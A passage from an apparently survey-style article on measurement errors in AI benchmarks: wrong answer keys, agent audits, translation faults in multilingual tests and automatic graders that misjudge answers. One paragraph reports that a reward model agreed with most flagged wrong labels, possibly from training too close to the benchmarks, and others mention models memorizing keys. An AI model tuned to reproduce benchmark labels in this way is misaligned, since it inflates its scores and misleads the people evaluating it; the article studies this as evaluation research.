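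All these figures depend on GPT-5.4, which decided whether a label was wrong after reading other models' arguments for both sides. If GPT-5.4 shares a misconception with the strong models on the panel, a correctly labelled item counts as a confirmed error. The researchers also reviewed the most suspicious items by hand and found that GPT-5.4 detected many failures but sometimes judged a label correct when the item had no single best answer.

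Much simpler statistics worked nearly as well. Counting how many of the ten best models missed each item gave a precision of 91.5% among the 200 top-ranked items. The number of models mattered more than the choice of statistic. Precision among the 100 top-ranked items was 98% with all 114 models and 71% with seven.

Before fitting the curves, Land and Bikel had to set aside items on which all models received the same verdict, including 27 that every generative model got wrong. They inspected those 27 by hand and found that 22 had a wrong label and five had no single best answer, so none was simply too hard. Most of the 27 come from a benchmark that compares two responses, where a one-sentence summary is often labeled better than a complete recipe or a working program.

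### Errors that pass from one benchmark to the next

Many benchmarks reuse questions from older ones without checking the answer keys. In one GSM8K problem, two neighbours each eat four apples a day for 30 days. They eat 240 in total, but the answer key gives 150. When other researchers turned GSM8K into a multiple-choice test, they kept 150 as the key and built the wrong options from models' errors, so 240 is not among the options.

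Errors can also enter when a problem is converted for another benchmark. One problem in the SciBench collection is to calculate how far a hawk's prey travels as it falls. The correct answer is 209.1 metres. MMLU-Pro has a ten-option version of the problem, with extra options written by a language model, and its answer key is 198.7 metres. JudgeBench, which tests model judges, reuses that version. The judge must choose the better of two responses, one answering 198.7 metres and the other 202.7. Both are wrong, but the judge gets the point only for choosing 198.7.

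Public keys can also influence the models that developers train. On the benchmarks that compare responses, the model Skywork-Reward V2 agreed with 78% of the labels that the statistics had flagged as wrong, while similar models agreed with 38%. This share, *m* in the score formula, raises the model's score without improving its judgements. Land and Bikel suspect that the training data overlapped with the benchmarks or that the developers optimized too closely for them, but the responses alone can't prove either.

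### A model that solves the item first

Response statistics require many models, but a single model can also audit answer keys. In the medical audit in *From Small to Large*, Claude Opus 5.5 chose its own answer before rating the key. A model that starts by judging the key may look for reasons why it is right. Answering first makes this less likely, but the key was visible throughout, so it could still have influenced the model's answer.

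The second reviewer, told to defend the answer key, upheld 92% of the auditor's flags. This figure measures agreement between the two reviewers, and it equals the auditor's precision only if the second reviewer reliably recognizes false alarms. The upheld flags hardly changed the ranking of the tested models.

Telling a model to disagree may not be enough. In a different medical experiment, *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) asked models to reconsider the answer when eight candidate answers had agreed. An instruction to play devil's advocate changed none of the 746 agreed answers. By contrast, documents with evidence against the answer changed 14 to 26.5% of the wrong answers, depending on the benchmark, and only 3.3 to 5.5% of the right ones. The reviewer in the medical audit did reject 11 flags, so the instruction had some effect there, but a reviewer with a current guideline to consult would be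 a stronger test.

The auditor flagged none of the 60 control questions, which is a good sign, but all twelve tested models had agreed with the key on these questions, so they were probably the easiest in the set. False alarms are more likely on hard questions, where the auditor may get the answer wrong.

A case from outside benchmarking shows how that can happen. In November 2026, a widely shared post on X reported 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers, which the post's author had identified with Claude Opus 5.5. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) recounts that an astrophysicist looked at a few of the claims about papers he knew. The first supposed error was a statement that simulations match observations. He thought the wording was perhaps generous but backed by evidence, and therefore not an error. Durrett concludes that many of the reported errors are mistakes by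 the AI. Nobody has checked all 872, so the model's precision is unknown. A research paper also makes many claims that a reader can dispute, whereas an answer key makes only one.

### Agents that inspect the whole task

In programming benchmarks and other complex tests, an item can consist of instructions, files, a reference solution and a program that tests the result, and there may be no short answer key to check. Any of these parts can contain a fault. An agent, which is a model that uses tools over many steps, can look for faults by opening the files and running commands.

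*Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this kind called Auto Benchmark Audit. One agent downloads the benchmark and puts every task into the same format. A second agent reads each task and looks for problems with the instructions, the computing environment and the evaluation, but doesn't count difficulty alone as a problem. It rates each problem as minor or major, cites the file that supports its claim and suggests a fix. The rating is based on the agent's estimate of whether most of five experienced developers, given only the instructions, could produce a solution that passes.

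The researchers ran it on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks, using Claude Opus 4.7. It reported a major issue in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor issues in another 15.1%. The shares varied widely:

| Benchmarks | Tasks with a major issue |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 13.2% |
| Coding | 14.1% |
| Science | 25.7% |
| Medicine | 41.5% |
| Safety and alignment | 42.2% |

These rates include issues other than wrong keys. In mathematics, for instance, 65% of the issues concerned the instructions. In one example of this kind of issue, the instructions ask for records to be sorted, but the test accepts only one order, which the instructions never mention.

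People then checked 56 of the major issues, from twelve prominent benchmarks. They fully confirmed 73% and at least partly confirmed 91%. If the 73% rate held for all the benchmarks, about 19% of tasks would have a confirmed major issue instead of 25.7%. This estimate is rough because the twelve benchmarks are not typical of the other 156.

To measure recall, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues used a list of 21 issues that the maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a benchmark of command-line tasks, had fixed independently. The agent, which in this test could also read recordings of earlier attempts at the tasks, found 14 of them (67%), or 17 (81%) counting partial matches. The maintainers' list included 58% of the agent's findings. The researchers reviewed some of the others and found that most were real issues, so the list was incomplete.

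Human checks fully confirmed 23 of 25 major issues on SWE-bench Verified. Removing the flagged tasks raised average scores by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, and it changed the ranking of the models. The higher averages are weaker evidence that the tasks were faulty, because removing sound but difficult tasks would also have raised them.

### Benchmarks at the limit of human expertise

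Even careful expert review can leave many errors in the hardest benchmarks. FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, is a set of very difficult mathematics problems written by experts. The problems had already passed one review when an AI-assisted review flagged about a third of them. In version 2, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, addressing errors in 42% of the problems.

That is 147 problems out of about 350. A third of 350 is about 117, so that review did not flag at least 30 or so of the faulty problems. If every error made a correct response count as wrong, a perfect model would have scored 58% on the old version. Models are especially useful as checkers here, because a reviewer may need days to solve a problem outside their own specialty. Many answers are also exact numbers or formulas that are hard to guess, so two models are less likely to agree by accident than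 on a multiple-choice test.

In 2025, the research lab FutureHouse used human experts and an AI agent that searches scientific papers to check the chemistry and biology questions without images in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions from many subjects. It estimated that about 29% of the questions it checked had answers that conflict with published research. Auto Benchmark Audit reported major issues in 137 of 500 questions (27%) from all subjects. The similar percentages don't directly confirm each other, because the second also counts unclear questions and covers more subjects.

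A benchmark can be difficult without being this unreliable. Each question in GPQA Diamond was accepted only after two independent experts had answered it correctly, and the same system found major issues in only 5 of the 198 questions. That number may be low partly because errors there are hard for a model to find. Land and Bikel's statistics flagged six GPQA questions, and they attributed this to strong models settling on a plausible wrong option. But they had assumed from the start that the GPQA keys were right, so nobody has shown that these six were false alarms.

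### Is a strong model that disagrees with the key probably right?

The answer depends on how often the model is wrong compared with the key. With the symbols from the score formula, *e* is the share of wrong keys, *a* is the model's accuracy on items with a right key and *m* is the share of wrong keys that the model repeats. The model disagrees with the key on *e*·(1 − *m*) of all items because the key is wrong, and on (1 − *e*)·(1 − *a*) because the model is wrong. Therefore

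probability that the key is wrong = *e*·(1 − *m*) / [*e*·(1 − *m*) + (1 − *e*)·(1 − *a*)]

The following invented cases all assume that the model repeats 30% of the wrong keys:

| Wrong keys | Model's accuracy | Probability that a disputed key is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 99% | 68% |
| 3% | 90% | 18% |
| 3% | 60% | 5% |
| 30% | 90% | 75% |
| 30% | 60% | 43% |

On a benchmark with few errors, even a model that is right 90% of the time is usually wrong when it disagrees with the key. Disagreement is good evidence of a wrong key when the model answers almost every question in the subject correctly, or when the benchmark has many errors. A high overall score doesn't show that the model is right about a disputed item, because accuracy differs between subjects and the disputed items tend to be hard for the model.

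Agreement among several models is much stronger evidence that a key is wrong, because models rarely all make the same mistake on questions they find easy. In Yue and Vance's study, at most six of more than 5,000 correct keys were wrongly flagged, or about 0.1%. With fewer models, more items get flagged. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, three models unanimously disagreed with 134 of 1,500 keys (8.9%) in MMStar, a benchmark with images. The paper treats these items only as candidates, because two models that are both wrong often pick the same wrong option.

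Even unanimous answers can be mostly wrong on harder questions. In *Unanimously Wrong*, all eight candidate answers agreed on 59% of the questions in MedQA, a medical benchmark, and 13.4% of these agreed answers were wrong according to the key. On MedXpertQA, which is much harder, they agreed on 29% of the questions and were wrong on 79% of those. Some of these keys may be wrong, given what the medical audit found, but hardly enough of them to explain the 79%.

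Models can also miss the same question when its key is correct. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, reviewed every multiple-choice exam question that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong keys, both in a high-school exam. The remaining questions were difficult, needed an image or referred to another question that the models hadn't seen.

Checking where models disagree with the answer key can't reveal errors that the models repeat. Models may repeat an error because they make the same mistake as the labeller or because they have memorized the key. Gema and colleagues found that some models scored at least as well on faulty MMLU questions as on sound ones in professional law and formal logic, which may be a sign of memorization.

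Models can also miss a faulty question because their answer matches its key. This can happen when two options are correct and the models choose the keyed one, or when a law question doesn't name a country and the models answer it under United States law, as its author did. Yue and Vance's recall of 40% covers only keys that the experts had corrected, so it doesn't measure how many of these ambiguous questions the models would find.

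## What do translation errors do to a benchmark?

Developers usually translate a benchmark's questions and keep the answers from the English version. If translation changes a question's correct answer, the key becomes wrong, and a model that answers the translated question correctly is marked wrong. In the score formula, such items add to *e*, the share of items with a wrong key.

### Fluent sentences with a different answer

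MGSM contains 250 school mathematics problems that professional translators translated from GSM8K into ten languages. In one problem, a glass costs $5, "but every second glass costs only 60% of the price". In the German version, "each additional glass" costs 60%. Ten glasses would cost $40 under the English rule (five at $5 and five at $3) but $32 under the German one (one at $5 and nine at $3). The German sentence is fluent, so a reader would have to compare it with the English to notice the error.

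Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, found more translation errors that change a question's meaning. The German translation of "How many girls are not in the girl scout?" omits the "not". Elsewhere, rounding prices to the nearest dollar became rounding them up, and "5 less" became "5 times less".

Machine translation produces similar errors. EU20 is a collection of five English benchmarks that the translation service DeepL rendered into 20 official languages of the European Union. Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, give these examples:

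| Benchmark | English | Translation | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, French | 600 C.E. to 1450 C.E. | 600 to 1450 B.C.E. | The history question covers the wrong era |
| MMLU, French | A 14-year-old boy who has grown breasts | The patient becomes female | The symptom points to a different diagnosis |
| MMLU, Slovenian | "Not wrong, Wrong" and "Not wrong, Not wrong" | "Not wrong, not wrong" for both | Two answer options are identical |
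| GSM8K, Danish | 2 miles | 3 km | The key still assumes 2 miles |

Some translation errors show up only when someone reads the whole item. *Recovered in Translation* (2026) describes how translating a question and its options separately can give away the answer through grammatical gender, for instance when the question ends in a feminine form and only one option is feminine. In questions that require combining two texts, each sentence can be fluent even though the name that links the texts is translated in two different ways. The audit plan in *XHotpotQA* (2026) therefore has two bilingual annotators judge the complete item. The plan also includes grading each error by its consequence, from cosmetic errors to ones that invalidate the answer key.

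### Faults that were already in the English

If the original question has a fault, a translator can only copy or correct it. In one MGSM problem, Adrien earns $40,000, 30% more than Lylah, and both salaries then rise by 40%. Their new total is about $99,077, but the answer key gives $95,200, which is correct only if Lylah earned 30% less than Adrien. Another problem asks how many fish two people caught, and its key incorrectly includes starfish in the total. Peter and colleagues reworded 22 of the 250 English questions (8.8%), mostly because the questions were ambiguous.

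*AdaMame* (2026), a paper about training models to reason in several languages, reports that MGSM-Rev2, the corrected version of MGSM, changed 22 questions in English and between 32 and 52 in each of the other languages the paper covers. If the 22 English changes carried over to every language, another 10 to 30 questions per language, or 4 to 12% of the questions, needed changes because of the translation.

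A translation error lowers the score in one language only, which makes models look worse at that language than they are. A fault in the English original has little effect on the gap between English and French, because it lowers the score in every language. Reviewers can confuse the two if they don't look at the source. For example, one ARC science question has "terrestrial plants" in the English where it should have "terrestrial planets", and the German version has the same mistake, so someone who reads only the German would blame the translator.

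Writing questions directly in the target language avoids translation errors but not other faults. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) reports an audit of two benchmarks for Indian languages, MILU and IndicIFEval. In MILU, the auditors dropped 525 rows and repaired 482 because of translation defects. In IndicIFEval, they flagged substantially more items in the part people wrote in Indian languages than in the translated part.

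### Why GPT-5 looked weak in French

Peter and colleagues at Google tested eleven models on the original MGSM. GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English but only 80.0% in French. It scored 95.2% in Swahili, although models have far less Swahili than French text to learn from. In French, it even scored below the smaller GPT-5 Nano (82.0%).

More than half of the gap came from the grader. All MGSM answers are whole numbers, and a rule-based grader extracts the number from the response and compares it with the key. A widely used script from the data science platform Kaggle deleted commas and treated every dot as a decimal point. A model answering in French may write two thousand as "2.000", which the script turned into 2. The researchers replaced the script with a function that takes the last number in the response, drops two zeros after a comma or dot, treating them as cents, and removes the remaining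 separators.

They then scored GPT-5's French answers with each correction alone and with both:

| | Original questions | Corrected questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original number extraction | 80.0% | 88.0% |
| New number extraction | 90.0% | 98.4% |

On 250 questions, the new number extraction alone added 25 correct verdicts and the corrected questions alone added 20. Together they added 46, presumably because one question needed both changes. The corrected questions also raised GPT-5's English score by 2 points to 99.6%, so they narrowed the gap between English and French by less than they raised the French score. The new extraction closed 10.0 points of the 17.6-point gap and the corrected questions closed another 6.4, leaving 1.2 points, or three questions.

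The two causes mattered to different degrees in other languages. Correcting the questions alone raised GPT-5's score in Japanese from 91.2% to 100%. In Bengali, the open model Gemma 3 27B rose from 45.2% to 86.4% with better number extraction alone, because it often wrote its answers in Bengali numerals. The extraction problem also affected some models more than others. In French, DeepSeek V3 gained nothing from the new extraction function, and its lead over GPT-5 shrank from 11.2 points to 0.4 after both corrections.

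On the corrected data, the largest difference between any two languages fell to 2 points or less for the three strongest models, and English was not the best language for any of them. Some weaker models still have a real gap between languages. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model, scores 99.6% in English and 81.2% in Swahili.

### The repair loop and the missing Tuesday

Reading every question in every language is slow, so the team looked for bad translations with a partly automatic loop:

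1. Several models answer every question in every language.
2. If most of the strong models fail a translated question, Gemini 2.5 Pro translates it again.
3. Gemini checks that the new translation preserves all the relevant facts.
4. The models try the new version. If they still fail, the loop starts again, or the researchers reword the question if they consider it ambiguous.

The loop catches only errors that make models fail. In one German problem, "Tuesday" had become "Thursday", which strictly speaking made the question invalid. Most models guessed the intended day and gave the expected answer, so the loop did not flag the question, and the researchers found the error only by reading it. A model can give the expected answer despite an error when the rest of the story makes the meaning clear, and it may also have memorized the English problem, which has been public for years. Looking for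 wrong answer keys through disagreement has the same weakness.

The loop also tends to raise scores by design, because it changes only questions that strong models failed and accepts a new version once they can solve it. A sound but difficult question could therefore be replaced by an easier one, which may explain some of the rise towards 100%. Gemini might also score higher on questions it translated itself, though the other strong models did about as well. Neither problem affects the 10-point gain in GPT-5's French score from number extraction, which was measured on the original questions.

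Finally, the method needs models that already solve nearly every question. On a harder benchmark, or in a language that models know poorly, most failures would come from the models' mistakes, not from translation errors, and the loop would retranslate many questions that were already translated correctly.

### What does an average translation error cost?

Thellmann and colleagues estimated the effect of translation errors on EU20. Professional linguists first marked the errors in 225 items, 25 in each of nine languages, with one linguist per language. They highlighted each faulty passage, classified it as an error of meaning or of language and style, rated it as major or minor, and corrected the translation. Four language models and xCOMET-XXL, a program that rates translations, also marked errors in the same items.

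A model's mark matched an annotator's if they overlapped by at least 80% of the shorter mark's length. In one German sentence, the marks were 60 and 40 characters long and shared 34, so the overlap was 34/40, or 85%. GPT-5.2 agreed best with the annotators by this measure. Its average F1 was 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement, and xCOMET-XXL came second with 0.28. GPT-5.2 found 44% of the passages the annotators had marked.

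GPT-5.2 did much better at deciding whether an item had any error at all, with an F1 of 0.95. But the annotators marked about six passages per item on average, so most items probably had an error. If 90% of items had one, a program that flagged every item would also reach 0.95. The score is therefore little evidence that GPT-5.2 can identify error-free translations.

#### The regression

For the effect on scores, the researchers used 651 translated items from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, with 4,993 answers from eight models. Comparing the accuracy on good and bad translations directly would be misleading, because a complicated question may be hard to translate and also hard to answer. They used logistic regression instead, which estimates how much one factor changes the chance of a correct answer while the other factors stay the same. The factors were:

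- whether the translation had at least one error, according to a model
- whether the English original had a fault, according to GPT-5.2
- whether the same tested model had answered the English original correctly
- the language, the benchmark and the tested model

The third factor is especially useful because when a model solves a problem in English but fails it in Danish, the mathematics is unlikely to be the reason.

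A translation error lowered the chance of a correct answer by 5.6 to 7.5 percentage points, depending on which of four language models marked the errors. With GPT-5.2's marks, the estimate was 6.8 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.1 to 10.6. Among items that the tested model had solved in English, the drop was 6 to 11 points. Faults in the English original lowered the chance by about 3.5 points, but this estimate was too uncertain to rule out no effect.

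By GPT-5.2's marking, 63% of the translated answers were to items with errors, so the average score was about 0.63 × 6.8, or 4.3 points, too low. This estimate averages over errors ranging from awkward phrases, which may not affect the score, to identical options, which may make a question impossible to answer. The result is also a correlation, and items with errors could differ from the others in ways the regression doesn't control for.

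#### Rankings

The researchers also used the regression to predict each model's score without translation errors, and the order of the eight models hardly changed. This is limited evidence, because the regression estimates a single effect for all eight models and so adjusts their scores by nearly equal amounts. MGSM provides some independent support. With the new number extraction in place, correcting the French questions raised the scores of all eleven models by similar amounts (7.2 to 10.0 points). Within one language, translation errors therefore act like other wrong answer keys and matter mainly when models have close scores. They do more harm to comparisons between a model's French and English scores.

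### Twelve benchmarks in Icelandic

An average over many languages can hide translations that are bad throughout. For *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, three of the authors, all with a background in Icelandic linguistics, read samples from twelve benchmarks: 250 items from the large ones and 10% of the smaller ones. They labelled each item valid, flawed or severely flawed. The last label covered wrong answers and poor machine translation. Two of the twelve benchmarks are different versions of ARC, one from the language technology company Miðeind and one from EuroEval, a European project that compares models.

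| Benchmark | Translation | Items read | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | By people, with local adaptation | 109 | No severely flawed items |
| ARC (Miðeind) | By Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 112 | 55% valid, 7% severely flawed |
| ARC (EuroEval) | By Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 112 | 20% valid, 37% severely flawed |
| MMLU | By machine | 28 | Less than 10% valid |
| HellaSwag | By machine | 250 | No valid items |

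The same model translated both versions of ARC, so its instructions and the processing around it probably made a large difference. Miðeind's version replaces foreign names with Icelandic ones, which turned Louis Pasteur into Louis Guðmundsson in a question about the process Pasteur invented. One question in EuroEval's version consists of the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times.

HellaSwag, in which a model chooses how a text continues, was also poorly translated into other languages. In *Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks*, Thellmann, Stadler and Färber (2026) ran automatic checks on EU20 and found a high share of mistranslations in HellaSwag but comparatively few in ARC.

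The Icelandic percentages are only approximate. The annotators knew that some of the benchmarks were machine-translated, which may have made them stricter. They also agreed poorly on some benchmarks. Their agreement on HellaSwag was 0.22, where 1 is full agreement, though they disagreed only about how bad the items were, and none of them accepted any item. The audit also didn't measure how translation errors affected scores, and a strong model can often understand a clumsy sentence and still answer correctly.

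#### A bird among the countries

Belebele is a reading test in 122 language variants. Its developers say that experts fluent in English and the target language created it without any machine translation. In the Icelandic version, the options for one question are meant to be countries and similar places, but the correct answer, Turkey, is translated as "kalkúnn" (the bird) instead of "Tyrkland" (the country).

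The auditors argue that nobody fluent in both languages would make this mistake, so the translators must have used machine translation for at least part of the text. The auditors had no records of how the translators worked, so the evidence is circumstantial, but the mistake is hard to explain otherwise. The share of valid items in their sample was also surprisingly low. A statement that people translated a benchmark is therefore not enough reason to trust the translation, and the errors in MGSM show that professional translators' work needs checking too.

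### Choosing what an expert should read

Some languages have too few experts to check every translation, but models can help choose which ones the experts read. *Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) tested this with Pali, the classical language of the Theravada Buddhist scriptures. Three models translated 15,493 passages into English. A panel of stronger models (GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6) then judged 3,000 of the translations, using a published English translation to help. A translation counted as faulty if at least two of the three judges found an error.

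Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, labelled 500 of the same translations:

| | Error according to Metzger | Valid according to Metzger | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error according to the panel | 185 | 102 | 287 |
| Valid according to the panel | 5 | 208 | 213 |
| Total | 190 | 310 | 500 |

The panel caught 185 of the 190 errors (97.4% recall), but only 185 of its 287 flags were correct (64.5% precision). Nearly all the false alarms were for supposed minor errors. For major errors, recall was 93.4% and precision was 72.6%. The 500 items included many that Metzger had picked because they were difficult or disputed, so these figures could be different for an ordinary batch. They also depend on one person's judgement.

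A newly translated text has no published translation to compare it with, so in a second test the same three models scored each translation from 0 to 100 after seeing only the Pali and the English. Reading the 10% with the worst scores would have caught 81.6% of the errors the panel considered major. This figure probably overstates how well the method works, because the same models supplied both the scores and the labels.

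Among the 500 items that Metzger labelled, the worst-scored 10% (50 items) contained 47.3% of the 91 major errors. Even a perfect ranking would have placed only 55% of the errors in that 10%, so the scores were quite close to the best possible result.

A panel of judges from the same class of models as the translators caught 61.4% of the major errors, compared with 81.6% for a panel of stronger models. This is a problem for anyone who used the best available model for the translation, because they have no stronger model to use as a judge.

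### Which checks work?

Back-translation means translating a text back into its original language and comparing the result with the original. It helps people who can't read the target language. When someone translates the German question about the girl scouts back into English, the missing "not" is obvious. But an error can disappear on the way back, since "kalkúnn" becomes "turkey" again. In Metzger's study, back-translation found many errors but added little to two other signals: how rare the source's wording was and how much the three translations differed. Reading the riskiest 20% of the sample, as judged by those two signals, caught 71.0% of the major errors, and adding back-translation raised this to 72.5%.

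Programs that give each translation a quality score are fast, but they miss many errors. *IndicDBBench* (Dawar, Karanth and colleagues, 2026) used one on a benchmark in which models turn questions about Indian public data into database queries. Two native speakers per language read all the low-scoring translations and a random sample of the others. In Hindi, Bengali and Marathi, they rejected 37 to 40% of the low-scoring translations and 4 to 5% of the random sample. One rejected translation changed maize to sorghum. Another changed "descending order" to ascending, so a request for the top ten districts would return the bottom ten.

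Because the program flagged so few translations, most errors were in translations it had passed. Outside Marathi, where it flagged far more, an estimated 76 to 89% of errors were in passed translations. A low score is a good reason to read a translation, but high-scoring translations need checking too. The unreliable scores also make it hard to tell how much translation errors contributed to the gap in the tested models' results, which averaged 9.0 points lower in the Indian languages than in English. The gap was about as large for the best-scored third of the questions as for the worst-scored third. This suggests that translation wasn't the main cause, but the scores are too unreliable to be sure.

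Language models that mark errors directly are more useful, especially for deciding what to read first. They still miss many passages that a professional would mark, and they mark some that contain no errors. According to *Recovered in Translation*, a model judge is better at detecting flaws when it compares several translations of the same text.

Native speakers are the best check if they compare the meaning with the original. MultiWikiQA is a benchmark that a model wrote from Wikipedia articles. Crowd workers rated the fluency of its Icelandic questions at about 2.68 out of 3 on average, but when the Icelandic auditors also considered whether questions and answers were correct, they accepted less than half of their sample. Two reviewers per item are better than one, since the pairs in the Indian study disagreed on 2 to 9% of translations, depending on the language. Science questions also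 need a reviewer who knows the terminology. For example, Miðeind's version of ARC translates "bi-flagellate" with a word that doesn't exist in Icelandic.

#### Large, medium and small languages

In widely spoken languages such as French or German, a bilingual reviewer can read the translated questions that strong models get wrong. The reviewer should also read a random sample of the other questions, because an error like the missing Tuesday will only turn up there. Bilingual reviewers are easy to find for these languages, so there is little reason to skip this review.

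In medium-sized languages such as Icelandic, a model may write convincing text and still be a poor checker. For GAMBIT+, a test of gender bias, Claude Sonnet 3.5 wrote pairs of translations that should differ only in the gender of an occupation. Claude Sonnet 3.7 checked them and put the accuracy of the Icelandic pairs at 86.75%. But Icelandic has few such pairs, because most of its occupation nouns are masculine whether they refer to a man or a woman, and many of the feminine forms in the data aren't real Icelandic words. A native speaker would have noticed the problem in the first few examples. Newer models are better at Icelandic, but developers should still have native speakers read a sample of whole items before publishing scores.

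A language's size doesn't reliably predict how well models find errors in it, though. In EU20, GPT-5.2 agreed with the annotators least in French (0.34) and most in Slovenian (0.78). Each language had 25 items and one annotator, so the difference may come from the annotators.

For small and classical languages, a panel of strong models can save scarce experts a lot of time. An expert who read only the 287 translations that the Pali panel flagged would have skipped 213 and missed five errors. But the panel had a published translation to help it, and we know of the five misses only from Metzger's own labels.

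## How often do automatic graders misjudge an answer?

A grader may reject a correct answer for many reasons, such as the French number format that lowered GPT-5's score on MGSM by ten points. In tests on mathematics, rule-based graders reject about 7 to 14% of correct answers on average, but they rarely accept wrong ones. They reject far more correct answers in general science. Model judges handle unusual formats better, but some accept many wrong answers.

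### From a response to a verdict

A grader has to find the final answer in the response (extraction), convert it to a standard form (normalization) and compare it with the answer key. Each of these steps can fail.

Benchmarks usually require the tested model to put its final answer in a box or after a fixed phrase so that a program can extract it. If the model omits the box or gives two answers, the program may extract the wrong text. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that extraction alone can change scores on MATH, a set of competition problems, by up to 10 points.

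Normalization removes differences that don't matter, such as extra spaces. If it removes too little, a correct answer still won't match the answer key. In one audit that the survey covers, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of a grader's failures on formats it was meant to handle. If normalization removes too much, wrong answers can pass. For instance, a program that deletes all units would treat 5 metres and 5 kilometres as the same answer.

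The simplest comparison checks whether two texts are identical, so it rejects "180 minutes" when the key says "3 hours". A computer algebra system, a program that manipulates formulas, can do better. For PHYBench's rope problem, it can subtract the key, √6*P*/18, from the rejected answer, *P*/(3√6), and simplify the result to zero, which proves that they are equal. PHYBench's own grader instead scores how much two formulas differ in form, so it gave the answer no credit.

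Checking answers with computer algebra fails when the software can't parse a formula or when the correct verdict depends on the question. *AutoVerifier* (Zhao, Shi and Shi, 2026) gives the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π, which are not equal. A grader should reject 1 + 3.14 if the question asks for an exact result, but may accept it in an applied problem that expects a rounded value.

A model judge can take the question into account, but it writes its verdict as text, and the program that reads this text can also fail.

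### Rejecting correct answers and accepting wrong ones

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three popular rule-based graders on responses to mathematics problems from four datasets. More than 99% of the answers the graders accepted were correct. But the graders rejected 14% of the correct answers on average, and 22% on the most difficult dataset. On general science questions, one grader rejected more than half of the correct answers. GPT-4o decided which answers were correct, and its labels agreed closely with human judgements on 1,000 examples.

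The settings of a grader can matter as much as the choice of grader. The audit that traced failures to spaces and punctuation tested four configurations of common mathematics graders on the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the key. Acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on half of the answers, so naming the library isn't enough for others to reproduce a score. Rules can also be too lenient. One grader accepted answers that were off by one whenever the key was 10,000 or more.

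Gupta and Joshi also directly compare a rule-based grader and a model judge on MATH-500, a subset of MATH. The last two rows of this table show the scores of two imaginary models, calculated from the error rates in that comparison.

| | Rule-based grader | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers rejected | 10.4% | 16.2% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 0% | 33.6% |
| Score of a model that is right 90% of the time | 80.6% | 78.8% |
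| Score of a model that is right 50% of the time | 44.8% | 58.7% |

With the model judge, for example, the weaker model gets 0.5 × 83.8% = 41.9 points for correct answers and 0.5 × 33.6% = 16.8 points for wrong ones. The true gap between the two models is 40 points, but the rule-based grader reduces it to 36 and the model judge to 20. False acceptances distort the comparison more than false rejections here because they mostly benefit the weaker model, which gives more wrong answers. Evaluators who know a grader's error rates can correct a score by reversing this calculation.

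A model judge can also be too strict. In another study in the survey, AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores mathematics answers, accepted 2.0% of the wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of the correct ones. Evaluators therefore have to measure both error rates for the judge they use.

### Models trained to check answers

Some developers have trained models specifically to compare answers with a key. One example is *CompassVerifier* (2025), which comes with its own test set, VerifierBench. Zhao and colleagues compared several graders on VerifierBench and three similar test sets, each of which contains answers already labelled as correct or incorrect:

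| Grader | Type | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Rules | 57% |
| Math-Verify | Rules and computer algebra | 66% |
| xVerify-8B | Trained to check answers | 84% |
| CompassVerifier-32B | Trained to check answers | 89% |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | General model | 91% |
| AutoVerifier | Rules, then GPT-5.4-Mini | 93% |

The general model did slightly better than these two specialized checkers, so a team with access to a good general model may not need a specialized one. AutoVerifier, the researchers' own system, applies narrow rules first and passes an answer to GPT-5.4-Mini only if none of the rules can decide. The rules decided 32% of the cases, and all of those decisions matched the labels.

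The labels themselves contain errors. The researchers examined 80 cases in which AutoVerifier disagreed with the label and found that 53 involved a labelling problem or an ambiguous question, while the other 27 were AutoVerifier's mistakes. If those cases are typical, AutoVerifier's true error rate is closer to 2% than to 7%.

Accuracy also doesn't show which kind of mistake a grader makes. Huang and colleagues tested older graders only on answers that a rule-based grader had not accepted, of which roughly one in six was correct. The best of them, general-verifier, accepted 86% of the correct answers, and 90% of the answers it accepted were correct. Out of 100 correct and 500 wrong answers, it would reject 14 correct ones and accept about 10 wrong ones, so its false rejection rate was 14% and its false acceptance rate about 2%. A general model from the same period, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted only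 51% of the correct answers.

A sensible default for mathematics is to check answers with rules first and use a model only for those that fail, because answers that pass the rules are almost always correct. In the researchers' tests, adding even a small general model let the grader accept about 3 percentage points more of the correct answers, and more than 98% of all accepted answers were still correct.

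### Physicists re-grade six benchmarks

In September 2026, a team led from Yale University (Ansari and colleagues) published the most detailed check of grading in physics so far. They wanted to know why leading models scored low on physics benchmarks although physicists found them very capable in practice. The study covers six benchmarks. Three use questions from public sources: UGPhysics has undergraduate exercises, PHYBench has questions up to Physics Olympiad level, and PRISM-Physics has advanced problems. Experts wrote original questions for the other three, which are HLE-Physics (the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam), CMT-Benchmark (condensed matter theory) and CritPt.

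For four of the benchmarks, doctoral students in physics reviewed all 250 questions on which the original grader had rejected GPT-5.6-Sol. They attributed each rejection to a benchmark error, a grader error or a model error:

| Benchmark | Rejections | Benchmark error | Grader error | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 56 | 13 | 40 | 3 |
| PRISM-Physics | 74 | 26 | 48 | 0 |
| UGPhysics | 22 | 18 | 3 | 1 |
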